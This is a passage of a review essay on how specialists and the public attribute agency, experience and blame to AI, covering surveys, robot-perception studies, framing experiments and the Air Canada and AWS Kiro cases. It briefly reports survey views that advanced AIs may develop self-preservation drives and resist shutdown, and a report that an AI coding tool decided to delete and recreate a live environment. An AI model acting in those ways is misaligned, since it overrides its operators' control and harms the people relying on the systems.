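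The two groups also mean different things by "agency". Dreksler and colleagues asked roughly a third of respondents which of the eight capacities something must have to have agency. Around 70% of each group chose desires and the ability to act on them, and 66% of each chose the ability to achieve goals. But 72% of the public required free will, compared with 50% of researchers. The public was also more likely than researchers to require subjective experience (45% vs. 27%) and emotions (43% vs. 23%).

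If a pollster asked whether ChatGPT has agency, the public might answer "no" more often than researchers even if the groups agreed about everything ChatGPT can do. Nearly half of the public takes the word "agency" to imply an ability to feel, which also complicates the distinction between agency and experience, although people rate planning and feeling separately when a survey asks about each. Asking about specific capacities is therefore a better way to compare the groups than asking about "agency".

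*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers who want to create intelligent systems are more likely to say that current systems are intelligent. This may be because people who think the goal is within reach are more likely to pursue it, or because people come to think well of what they are building. Calling a system intelligent is a weaker claim than saying it has aims.

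### Jobs that seem to require feelings

Some of the largest differences in the survey concern what an AI system would need in order to do human work. Respondents said whether an AI would need subjective experience to do each of 13 tasks, such as writing a hit song or running a political campaign, as well as a skilled human. The public was more likely than researchers to say yes for every task, and the difference was statistically significant for 11 of them.

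Most of the public thought that experience was necessary for a therapist (68%, compared with 43% of researchers), a fair judge (61% and 33%) and the author of a complex book (56% and 34%). Fewer people in both groups thought it was necessary for chatting convincingly online (31% and 21%). Researchers who thought experience was necessary were a minority for every task.

These answers suggest that the two groups could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose trials showed that an AI system was as good a therapist as a skilled human. Most researchers with a view would see no reason to conclude that it felt anything. Someone who thinks therapy requires feelings would have to accept that the system had them, deny that it was really doing therapy, or give up the assumption. Dreksler and colleagues did not test which option people would choose. If many accepted that the system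 had feelings, the two groups' forecasts could move apart as AI systems improve, even though they were close in 2024.

### Rights, bans and regulation

The groups also differed on policy. For these questions, respondents considered AI systems that do have subjective experience, so their answers are not opinions about regulating AI in general.

The public was more cautious than researchers. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build such systems and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. Two-thirds of researchers opposed a government ban, while the public was divided, with 41% against and 31% in favour. Most of the public (66%) wanted governments to regulate now, but researchers split almost evenly, with 41% in favour and 40% against.

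Researchers and the public also agreed on a good deal. Large majorities of both groups rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. Most researchers (68%) and most of the public (85%) wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. The question did not specify whether the harm would fall on people or on the AI systems, so it is unclear what they wanted safeguards against.

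About three-quarters of both researchers and the public said such a system should be accountable for its actions, but only about three in ten researchers and a third of the public said it should have the autonomy to act freely. Many people in both groups would therefore hold a system responsible without giving it that autonomy.

In one experiment, a lack of safeguards affected support for an AI project more than expertise did. Respondents imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience. Reading that the company had no safeguards against the model having painful experiences lowered support for the project by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with reading nothing about safeguards. Researchers and the public differed by only 0.3 points on average.

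In this survey, researchers were more likely than the public to say that some AI system already acted on desires, but less likely to want bans or regulation. The policy questions were about machines that feel, not machines with aims, so this is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to treat support for regulation as a sign that people see agency in AI.

### Tools or agents: divisions among specialists

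*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind specialists' disagreements about catastrophic risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

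Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two most relevant to agency concern future systems, not current ones. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". In the other cluster, which Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect AI to have self-preservation drives and to believe that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

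These clusters group beliefs, and may not correspond to two camps of people. Field linked two beliefs when the correlation between them was at least 0.25, a modest threshold, so many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster. The average ratings for the two statements about goals and drives were 3.1 and 3.4, close to the neutral midpoint. A specialist could also agree with both without contradiction by expecting AI systems to be tools for the next few decades and self-preserving machines only much later.

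The three professional groups disagreed far more about danger than about drives, as their average ratings show.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
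| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

All three groups leaned slightly toward expecting self-preservation drives. They disagreed mainly about whether people could still control a system with such drives, which depends on its abilities and surroundings as well as its goals. An engineer may accept that a future system would resist being switched off and still be confident that someone could switch it off.

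The figures for safety researchers are all consistent with averages of seven people's answers, so it seems that three of the ten did not rate these statements. The industry averages seem to come from 14 people. With samples this small, a gap of two points on a five-point scale is probably still real, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goals are. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Another idea was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become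 more capable than humans. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the tool view was only 0.19, so knowledge of the idea accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. Respondents' views barely changed after Field had them read a short text, usually a warning about advanced technology. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine-learning methods, so it would be misleading to call them simply better informed.

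Some respondents also gave opinions in their own words. One, commenting on current systems, wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", and that intelligence and autonomy are separate things. The survey does not show how many others would have agreed.

### Interviews and expectations about the future

Specialists and laypeople seem to describe AI in similar ways when they can choose their own words. For *Reflection of Its Creators*, a study led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Both groups described AI in terms of the traits they thought set humans apart. When they discussed ethics, both focused on AI as something that people make and use. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the two groups had similar perceptions but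 expressed them slightly differently.

Interviews with 45 people can't show how common any view is, but they suggest that the similarities in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues didn't arise only because everyone had to choose from the same list of answers.

A German study found a bigger gap, but it asked about the future effects of AI. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study, in which Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated a random selection from 71 scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI tutoring students, making medical diagnoses or destroying humanity.

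On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Expected benefits affected the experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, whereas risks mattered much more to the public. The experts' ratings also varied more between scenarios, while the public viewed almost all of them with similar concern.

In the scenarios most relevant to agency, AI escapes human control or makes political and military decisions by itself. Both groups distinguished these scenarios from supportive uses such as health monitoring, but the public was more inclined to treat them all as one serious threat. The experts thought apocalyptic outcomes were very unlikely.

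This difference in expectations is real, but it doesn't show that the public sees more goals in AI than specialists do. Whether AI makes military decisions within ten years depends partly on what generals and governments choose, and a machine without aims of its own could still do great harm. The answers also date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and news coverage was intense.

### How large is the gap?

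In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, specialists and the public differ most, by about 25 percentage points, on whether judges and therapists need subjective experience, whether governments should regulate now, and whether developers should never build machines that feel. They differ less on agency, by 19 points on achieving goals, 12 on acting on desires and not at all on forming intentions. Their median estimates of the chance that AI has subjective experience by 2024, 2034 or 2100 differ by at most 10 points, and their median estimates of the chance that it never will differ by 15.

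Even the wider gaps between researchers and the public are small compared with the disagreement among researchers. When estimating the chance that an AI system will have experience by 2100, a quarter of researchers said 30% or less and a quarter said 95% or more. This 65-point range is more than six times the difference between the median researcher and the median member of the public.

The published percentages imply that two researchers picked at random would disagree 68% of the time about when AI will have desires and act on them, while a researcher and a member of the public would disagree 74% of the time. The figures are 52% and 59% for whether a fair judge needs experience, one of the questions on which the two groups differ most. A researcher is therefore only slightly more likely to disagree with a member of the public than with another researcher.

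Different kinds of specialists may disagree with each other more than specialists disagree with the public. In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry specialists were two points apart on a five-point scale when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other survey, which also used a five-point scale, researchers and the public differed by at most 0.9 points on any policy question. This comparison is rough because the questions were different and Field's groups were tiny, but it suggests that a panel of "AI experts" could reach quite different conclusions depending on who was on it.

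Small differences between individuals can still matter for policy, because governments respond to majorities. In 2024, two-thirds of the public would have supported a proposal to immediately regulate machines that have feelings, while AI researchers would have been evenly split.

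## Does technical knowledge make people see less agency?

There is only weak evidence that understanding a machine makes people see less agency in it. One small study found that roboticists favoured mechanical explanations of a robot's behaviour more than psychotherapists did. Other robot studies found that technical background made no difference, or that people used more mental language about a robot after learning how it worked. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers were more likely than the public to say that some existing system acts on desires.

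### The usual explanation

Most of this research draws on a 2007 theory of anthropomorphism by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises it, people are more likely to see human qualities in a thing when their knowledge of humans comes to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict it, and when they lack social connection.

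Technical knowledge may make people see less agency in a robot because it gives them other ways to explain what the robot does. Everyone has a lifetime of practice in explaining what people do by what they want and believe. Someone who has no idea how robots work will explain a robot the same way, so if it leans toward its opponent's cards, they will say it is trying to cheat. A roboticist can also think of a badly calibrated motor. That explanation may be good enough, so the roboticist has less need for one about cheating. Long contact with a robot should have a similar effect, because its behaviour becomes familiar and no longer needs explaining.

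The theory does not clearly predict that specialists will see less agency, though. Dreksler and colleagues cite several studies in which people attributed more mind to a robot when they were trying to anticipate or explain its behaviour. People who build and test machines regularly do this, so their work could lead them to explain a machine's behaviour in mental terms even though they know how it works mechanically.

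### Roboticists and psychotherapists

Roselli, Navare and Wykowska (2024) gave roboticists and psychotherapists the InStance Test, where people move a slider between a mechanical explanation (0) and a mental one (100) of what the robot iCub is doing. The roboticists had a doctorate in robotics or were studying for one. The psychotherapists had finished or were finishing several years of training after a master's degree, so both groups had spent a similar time in education. The researchers expected the therapists to score higher, because their work trains them to reason about other people's minds and they knew little about robots.

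The 12 roboticists who completed the test averaged 36.7, and the 14 therapists averaged 51.9. If the professions did not really differ, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). The size of the gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 28.1 points.

To see how robust the result was, the researchers simulated the comparison 10,000 times using the averages and spreads they observed. The difference was significant in 66% of the simulations, an estimated power of 0.66. Even if the true gap is as large as the one they found, a repeat study with the same sample size would not find a significant difference about a third of the time. Small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effects, so the real chance of missing the gap is probably higher.

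The groups differed in more than training. All 14 therapists were women, while nine of the 12 roboticists were men, and the therapists were about six years older on average. These differences are less worrying because Marchesi and colleagues found no link between InStance scores and gender or age among 106 people. Still, a study with no male therapists can't fully separate the effects of profession and gender. The roboticists also worked at the Italian Institute of Technology, where the researchers were based, and may have known iCub better than roboticists elsewhere would.

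The main result compares the two professions only with each other, so it can't show whether roboticists see less agency than other people or therapists see more. In the earlier study by Marchesi and colleagues, 106 people averaged 40.7, about four points above the roboticists and 11 below the therapists. Judging by the spread of scores in the two studies, the roboticists' difference from the public could easily be due to chance, while the therapists' probably isn't. The comparison is rough, because the earlier participants read the explanations online and the professionals heard them in a laboratory, but it suggests that the gap between the professions may have more to do with therapists than with knowledge of robots.

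Marchesi and colleagues also compared the 17 participants who had some familiarity with robots to the 89 who had none. Those with some familiarity averaged 36.7 out of 100, and those with none averaged 41.5. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. If technical knowledge does lower scores on this test, the effect may be around five points.

### What the brain recordings add

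Before the test, Roselli and colleagues recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps while they rested. The therapists had more gamma activity (28 to 45 cycles per second) than the roboticists at five electrodes toward the back right of the head. Other studies have linked gamma activity to reasoning about minds. The groups did not differ in the slower beta range.

Cosmos' *Showing what we think about robots* describes the laboratory's earlier study of 52 volunteers, in which people who preferred mechanical explanations had more beta activity at rest, and people who preferred mental explanations had more gamma activity during the test. The comparison of professions did not reproduce the beta difference, and it found the gamma difference at a different stage.

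The recordings suggest that the two groups differed in more than how they moved a slider. They don't show that knowledge of robots caused the difference, since participants had not yet seen any pictures of iCub. The difference could come from training in therapy, gender, age or whatever led people to choose these careers.

### Lessons, schooling and time with a robot

A better way to test the effect of knowledge is to teach people about a robot and see whether their answers change. Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2023), in *The role of prior exposure*, did this with Italian students aged 18 and 19. The students completed half of the InStance Test before a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what they are used for, and the other half of the test after it. The lecture ended with two videos of iCub watching films with a person. The first showed the scene from that person's view, and the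 second showed that an experimenter in another room was operating the robot. The researchers wanted the students to understand that a robot is a machine without a will of its own.

Scores went up after the lecture. The published averages can be split by type of school, and the figures for the purely scientific school are calculated from the others.

| Type of school | Students | Average before | Average after |
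|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 56 | 34.5 | 41.7 |
| Scientific, without a technical component | 41 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Technical or scientific-technical | 37 | 39.8 | 53.9 |

Students with technical schooling scored significantly higher than the art students, and after the lecture their average was slightly higher than the psychotherapists'. The researchers had predicted the opposite. But they compared technical students with art students only after finding no difference between the art students and all the science and technical students combined, so the result could be due to chance. The increases in the art and technical students' scores did not differ significantly.

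The overall rise isn't strong evidence that knowledge increases attribution either. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, and students judged different stories before and after it. Scores vary widely from story to story, so the later stories may have suited a mental explanation better.

The researchers suggest that people come to like what they are exposed to, and so become more likely to treat it as an intentional agent. They also considered whether the students, having learned that people often control robots remotely, were attributing intentions to a hidden operator. To test this, they checked whether scores rose more for stories with a person in the picture. The scores did not, but this does not rule out the idea, because the operator in the video was in another room. A student who thought someone was steering iCub would have had good reason to say that it was trying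 to cheat, and would have based that mental explanation on knowledge of how robots are controlled.

Time spent with a robot has had little clear effect. In *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* (Abubshait and Wykowska, 2020), people sat opposite the robot iCub and identified letters on two screens while it repeatedly looked at one screen or the other. Three groups did this 96, 176 or 256 times. Converted to a 100-point scale, InStance scores rose by about six points in the first two groups and by less than one in the third. Roselli, Navare and Wykowska cite this as evidence that longer exposure makes people less likely to take the intentional stance, but even the longest exposure did not lower the average score. Pandemic lockdowns also cut the sample from a planned 63 people to 27, and the researchers excluded one of those.

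Studies have produced conflicting findings about years of education. Roselli, Navare and Wykowska cite a 2020 study by Ghiglino and Wykowska in which people with less education were more likely to take the intentional stance, perhaps because they had learned less about technology. Marchesi and colleagues found no link with education, even though their participants had between 8 and 24 years of it. Years of education are a poor measure of technical knowledge, since a historian and an engineer may have the same number.

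Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022), in *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented*, compared people with technical backgrounds, such as engineering and computer science, with people without them. The 147 participants whose data they analysed played an online ball-tossing game with what they believed were the robot iCub and another person. The other player soon stopped throwing the ball to iCub. Technical background made no detectable difference to how often participants threw the ball to the robot.

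After watching a video of people mounting and calibrating iCub, participants threw the robot the ball 58% of the time, up from 52%. A video of iCub acting toward a goal produced a smaller, statistically insignificant rise, to 56%. The researchers had expected the second video to have the larger effect. But the game measures willingness to include a robot, and someone might throw iCub the ball out of fairness or curiosity without thinking that it wants anything.

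All of these robot studies come from the laboratory that developed the InStance Test, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them.

### Knowledge and use of chatbots

Research on chatbots does not show that familiarity makes people more sceptical. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites the 2024 survey in which people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute conscious experience to it, but the larger study by Colombatto and colleagues a year later found no detectable effect of ordinary chatbot use. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Kang and Yun asked 123 people to rate passages written by a Claude model. Participants who knew more about language models thought AI consciousness was more likely, as did those who used them more.

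In a larger international study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), 1,100 people in ten countries judged how humanlike a chatbot was. Heavy and light users of AI again did not differ significantly, but participants in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria gave ratings more than half a standard deviation higher than participants in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Researchers who compare specialists in one country with laypeople in another could mistake a difference between countries for an effect of knowledge.

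The best support for the usual explanation comes from research on AI literacy, or how well people understand AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) uses cross-country data and six further studies to show that people with lower AI literacy are usually more willing to use AI, and are more likely to see it as magical. According to a university summary of the research, GW TAI's *Professor Gil Appel Finds Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, they also tend to credit AI with human traits like empathy and humour when it does tasks that seem to call for those traits.

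This suggests that understanding AI can make it seem less human. But empathy is closer to experience than to agency, and the main outcome was willingness to use AI. Someone could learn that a chatbot has no empathy and still expect it to pursue a goal.

Teaching people about AI may not have the same effect as their existing AI literacy. Han followed 23 learners through a beginner programming course that used ChatGPT. By the end, they saw more human psychological traits in the chatbot than they had at the start. This is weak evidence because the study was small and had no comparison group. The learners also practiced using ChatGPT, so the lessons alone may not explain the change.

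All of these chatbot studies measured how conscious or humanlike people thought AI was, or how willing they were to use it, so they provide little evidence about whether technical knowledge changes how much planning and goal pursuit people see in AI.

### Three kinds of expertise

Some of the confusion arises because people use "expertise" to mean knowing how a machine works, having used it for a long time, or having studied its behaviour systematically. A person can have any one of these without the others.

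An engineering degree teaches people how a system works, which is most useful for ruling out behaviors. Someone who knows that a chatbot's software passes nothing from earlier conversations to the model won't expect the chatbot to hold a grudge from yesterday, but they may not be able to predict how it will react to a new insult.

Long-term users see many examples of a chatbot's behaviour but few controlled comparisons. A person who talks to a chatbot every day may notice that it gives way when contradicted and conclude that it wants to please. It might instead be reacting to particular words in the complaint, and ordinary use rarely shows which explanation is right. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that developers often design chatbots to seem emotionally responsive and humanlike, which can make it unrealistic to expect people with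 little AI literacy to correct their first impression.

Studying behaviour systematically means changing one thing at a time. A tester could reword the complaint, or keep the wording and remove anything that would please the user. This is the most direct way to find out whether a goal explains what the system does, and it requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

The comparison of roboticists with therapists mixed these kinds of expertise. The roboticists knew how robots work, while the therapists had studied human behaviour. None of the experiments tested specialists in AI behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Field's survey, in which safety researchers were less inclined than industry specialists to expect future AIs to be tools without goals. But the survey included only about seven safety researchers, and they may have chosen safety research because they already held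 that view.

### Other reasons why specialists might answer differently

That kind of self-selection could also explain the gap between roboticists and therapists. People who prefer mechanical explanations may go into robotics, and people who like thinking about minds may become therapists. Their answers would then have differed before any training.

The school study gives this idea little support. Before the lecture, students with technical schooling had the highest average and students at the purely scientific school had the lowest, so students with an early interest in technology did not consistently favor mechanical explanations. But few of these students will become roboticists. A more informative study would test robotics students and students of another subject at the start and end of their degrees.

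Professional habits of speech are another possible cause. Engineers may learn to avoid saying that a machine "wants" something, because it is imprecise or invites ridicule, while therapists routinely talk about wants and beliefs. The InStance Test asks people to choose between two descriptions, so its results are likely to reflect these habits. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, note that surveys based on pictures or written scenarios capture people's considered view of a behaviour, which may differ from their direct reaction to it. Time to reflect also lets roboticists choose the answer their profession finds more acceptable.

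The words people use can also differ from what they believe or expect. Viewers call Donald Duck angry without believing that he has a mind, and a roboticist could avoid describing a robot in mental terms but still expect it to behave as if it had a goal.

Not every technical field discourages mental language. AI researchers routinely write about agents and goals, which may be one reason they were more willing than the public to say that some AI system has desires. In a student thesis on an abstract robot, Bossema found that people familiar with robot technology liked the robot more than others did, especially among participants who saw it as having intentions. Familiarity does not seem to have made them dislike the idea of a robot with intentions.

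Asking roboticists and therapists to predict what iCub will do next could separate how they talk about the robot from what they expect it to do. If their predictions matched, the 15-point gap between them would mostly reflect a difference in how they talk. The InStance Test can't establish whether their predictions would match, or which profession was right. Its stories are fictional, and the researchers digitally edited the pictures in ten of the 34, so there is no fact about why iCub leaned toward the cards.

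### Why language models may be different

The usual explanation assumes that a specialist's knowledge accounts for the behaviour in question, which is reasonable for many robots. If an engineer wrote a rule that makes a robot turn its head toward a moving hand, that rule explains the movement, and calling the robot curious adds little.

The developers of a language model choose its architecture, its training data and what the training rewards, but they don't write a rule for each thing it will do. Knowing that a model learned to predict text explains how it can write a complaint about a software maintainer, but not why it complained in one case and apologised in another. To explain that, a specialist needs to know what instructions and other text the model was given and how it has behaved in similar cases. A layperson could learn much of this too.

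Complete knowledge of a mechanism can also be too detailed to use for predicting behaviour, as with the voltages in a chess computer. The numbers inside a language model determine what it does, apart from any randomness in how it picks words, but no person could use a list of them to work out whether the model will refuse a request. In practice, a specialist would have to run the model to find out.

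The roboticists' lower scores are therefore a poor guide to how engineers judge language models. An engineer who can't explain a model's behaviour in mechanical detail may attribute it to the model's goals and beliefs as much as anyone else does. Another may insist that the model is only predicting text, even when that description doesn't help anyone work out what it will do next.

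## Who gains from calling an AI system an agent or a tool?

People who disagree about AI agency often accuse each other of choosing words that serve their own interests. Companies supposedly say "agent" to impress customers, and their critics supposedly say "tool" to make the companies seem less important. Experiments support the claim that wording changes what people believe about AI systems, although the effects are smaller and less consistent than many writers assume. But most of the evidence that people choose the wording that serves them is circumstantial.

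### Companions, machines and tools

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a short video could change how much of a mind people see in language models. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing. Some watched no video, and the others watched one of three, each under five minutes long, that shared a narrator, introduction and ending. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video explained which tasks models suit, and the companion video presented models as possible social partners with intentions. The researchers based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

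Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. For capacities such as reasoning and remembering, the companion-video group averaged 5.00 and everyone else averaged 4.47.

The capacities closest to agency scored much lower. Chen and colleagues grouped the 40 items statistically, and intentions, beliefs and free will fell into a group they called "emotional". The companion video raised this group's average from 1.62 to 2.15, so people who had just heard a language model described as a partner with intentions still mostly doubted that it had them.

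Some participants may have been repeating what the video told them. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, which makes this less likely. Participants could still have guessed what answers the researchers expected, though. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with no video, perhaps because most people already think of language models as something like machines or tools.

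Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025 and found the same effect. This time participants also answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, but those who had watched the machine video followed self-contradictory answers less often (57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants). This apparent caution would not necessarily have made them more accurate, because Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones.

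### Human-like descriptions and trust

Many writers worry that human-like descriptions make people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, looked for this effect in 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, and on the whole did not find it.

They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One used human-like language, such as saying that the software knows or decides things, and the other avoided it. Each participant saw one product of a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which they would be more likely to trust. If human-like language increased trust, participants should have chosen the product described that way more often. They chose it 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from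 an even split. The result was the same when participants chose which product would give its users better output.

The exceptions included recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which people preferred human-like descriptions. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of two rounds, but not in the second, which used a different kind of human-like language. Preferences for two legal products went in opposite directions. Participants aged 61 to 65 favoured human-like descriptions, while most other age groups showed no clear preference. The researchers ran dozens of comparisons, so chance probably explains some of these results.

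The method could also have missed a small effect. Participants had to choose between two different products, and many explained their choice by what the products did, for example by saying that a mistake about hobbies matters less than one about money. Choosing one product over another also doesn't show how much someone trusts either. But the result is consistent with the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people who had watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 and 4.31 out of 7).

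Plain descriptions can also mislead people, even when they are technically accurate. Some replaced "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "automatic pattern matching", and a few participants concluded that the product did not use AI. One said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI".

### What each side stands to gain

Companies that sell AI have a reason to make it sound capable. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) quotes Google's claim that its Gemini model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code" and Microsoft's that Copilot "promises to unlock productivity for everyone". A product that does a worker's job can also sell for more than one that helps the worker do it.

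These sentences are weak evidence of a strategy, though, because English speakers describe most products this way. Saying that a washing machine "removes stains" doesn't imply that it has goals. The experiments also give companies little reason to use human-like wording to win trust, and a company selling office software might do better to call its product a "tool".

When something goes wrong, a company that sells AI software gains from calling it a tool, because people usually blame a tool's user rather than the tool. A company that uses the software to serve its customers may gain from calling it an agent, because an independent agent could take the blame in the company's place. The common charge that companies say "agent" when selling and "tool" when liable therefore fits sellers of AI better than businesses that deploy it.

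Safety researchers also have a stake, because their field attracts more money and attention if AI systems might pursue dangerous goals. Some of their colleagues already object to how freely they use mental language when they look for scheming. Critics of the industry have built reputations on the claim that companies exaggerate, and evidence of real goals in AI systems would embarrass some of them. Journalists gain from using striking verbs, and academic authors may too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Ibrahim and Cheng's finding that sentences describing AI in human terms are becoming more common in the abstracts of computer-science papers. That could be because such sentences attract readers, or because systems now do more things that are awkward to describe any other way.

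Users may want a companion, someone to blame, or credit for themselves. A lonely person has a reason to see a mind in a chatbot, which may partly explain why users of companion apps rate ChatGPT as more conscious than other people do. An artist who wants credit for work made with AI has a reason to call the AI a tool. In an experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people gave an AI system more responsibility for a work when they read a description of the system as an artist than when they read that an artist had used it.

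The most direct evidence that self-interest affects these judgments also concerns users. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, with 1,259 participants, on situations in which a person and an AI system were both involved in wrongdoing. Participants held the AI morally responsible when they themselves had done wrong, but not when someone else had. Someone who blames an AI only when doing so excuses their own behavior can't be basing the judgment purely on what the AI is like. No comparable experiment exists for companies, safety researchers or critics, so the argument that self-interest affects their judgments rests on what they stand to gain.

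### Two companies explain a failure

The best-known case of a company distancing itself from its own software was a small dispute over an airline refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after travelling. Another page on the site ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

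In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

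The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports often present it as Air Canada's own argument. According to the decision, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", and did not explain why. "Agent" here is a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. The argument is about who should pay, and Air Canada could have made it without believing that the chatbot had any goals. It is also unclear whether the argument would have helped, since businesses are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers.

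Amazon took the opposite position after an outage at its cloud-computing business in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error".

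Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame its engineers rather than the product. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a series of incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. It cites CNBC's report that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting where the documents were to be used. The press tended to blame the product, as in The Decoder's headline *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

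The two accounts of the outage are compatible, however. Amazon said someone had set the access controls wrongly. The Decoder notes that Kiro reportedly had operator-level permissions, and that Amazon required a second person's review only afterwards. Kiro may have chosen a drastic way to carry out its task, and the engineers may also have been wrong to give it that power.

### Does calling software an agent move blame?

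Grammar can affect how much people blame a human. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read about a restaurant accident. Those who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than those who read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated the result.

It is less clear that the same trick works for AI. Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a story in which a program called Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous home cure. One version made the program the subject of active verbs, as in "made an error." The other presented it as an instrument that a company had designed. On a 100-point scale, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 on average in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. They rated the company's responsibility at 72 and 69.

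Petersen and Almor nonetheless conclude that agent wording led less experienced students to hold the AI more responsible, and students in general to hold the company less responsible. These effects appear only in statistical models that account for each student's experience with AI. In the simple averages, students held the company slightly more responsible with agent wording. These results are too fragile to support their warning that agent wording can cause people to stop holding AI companies to account.

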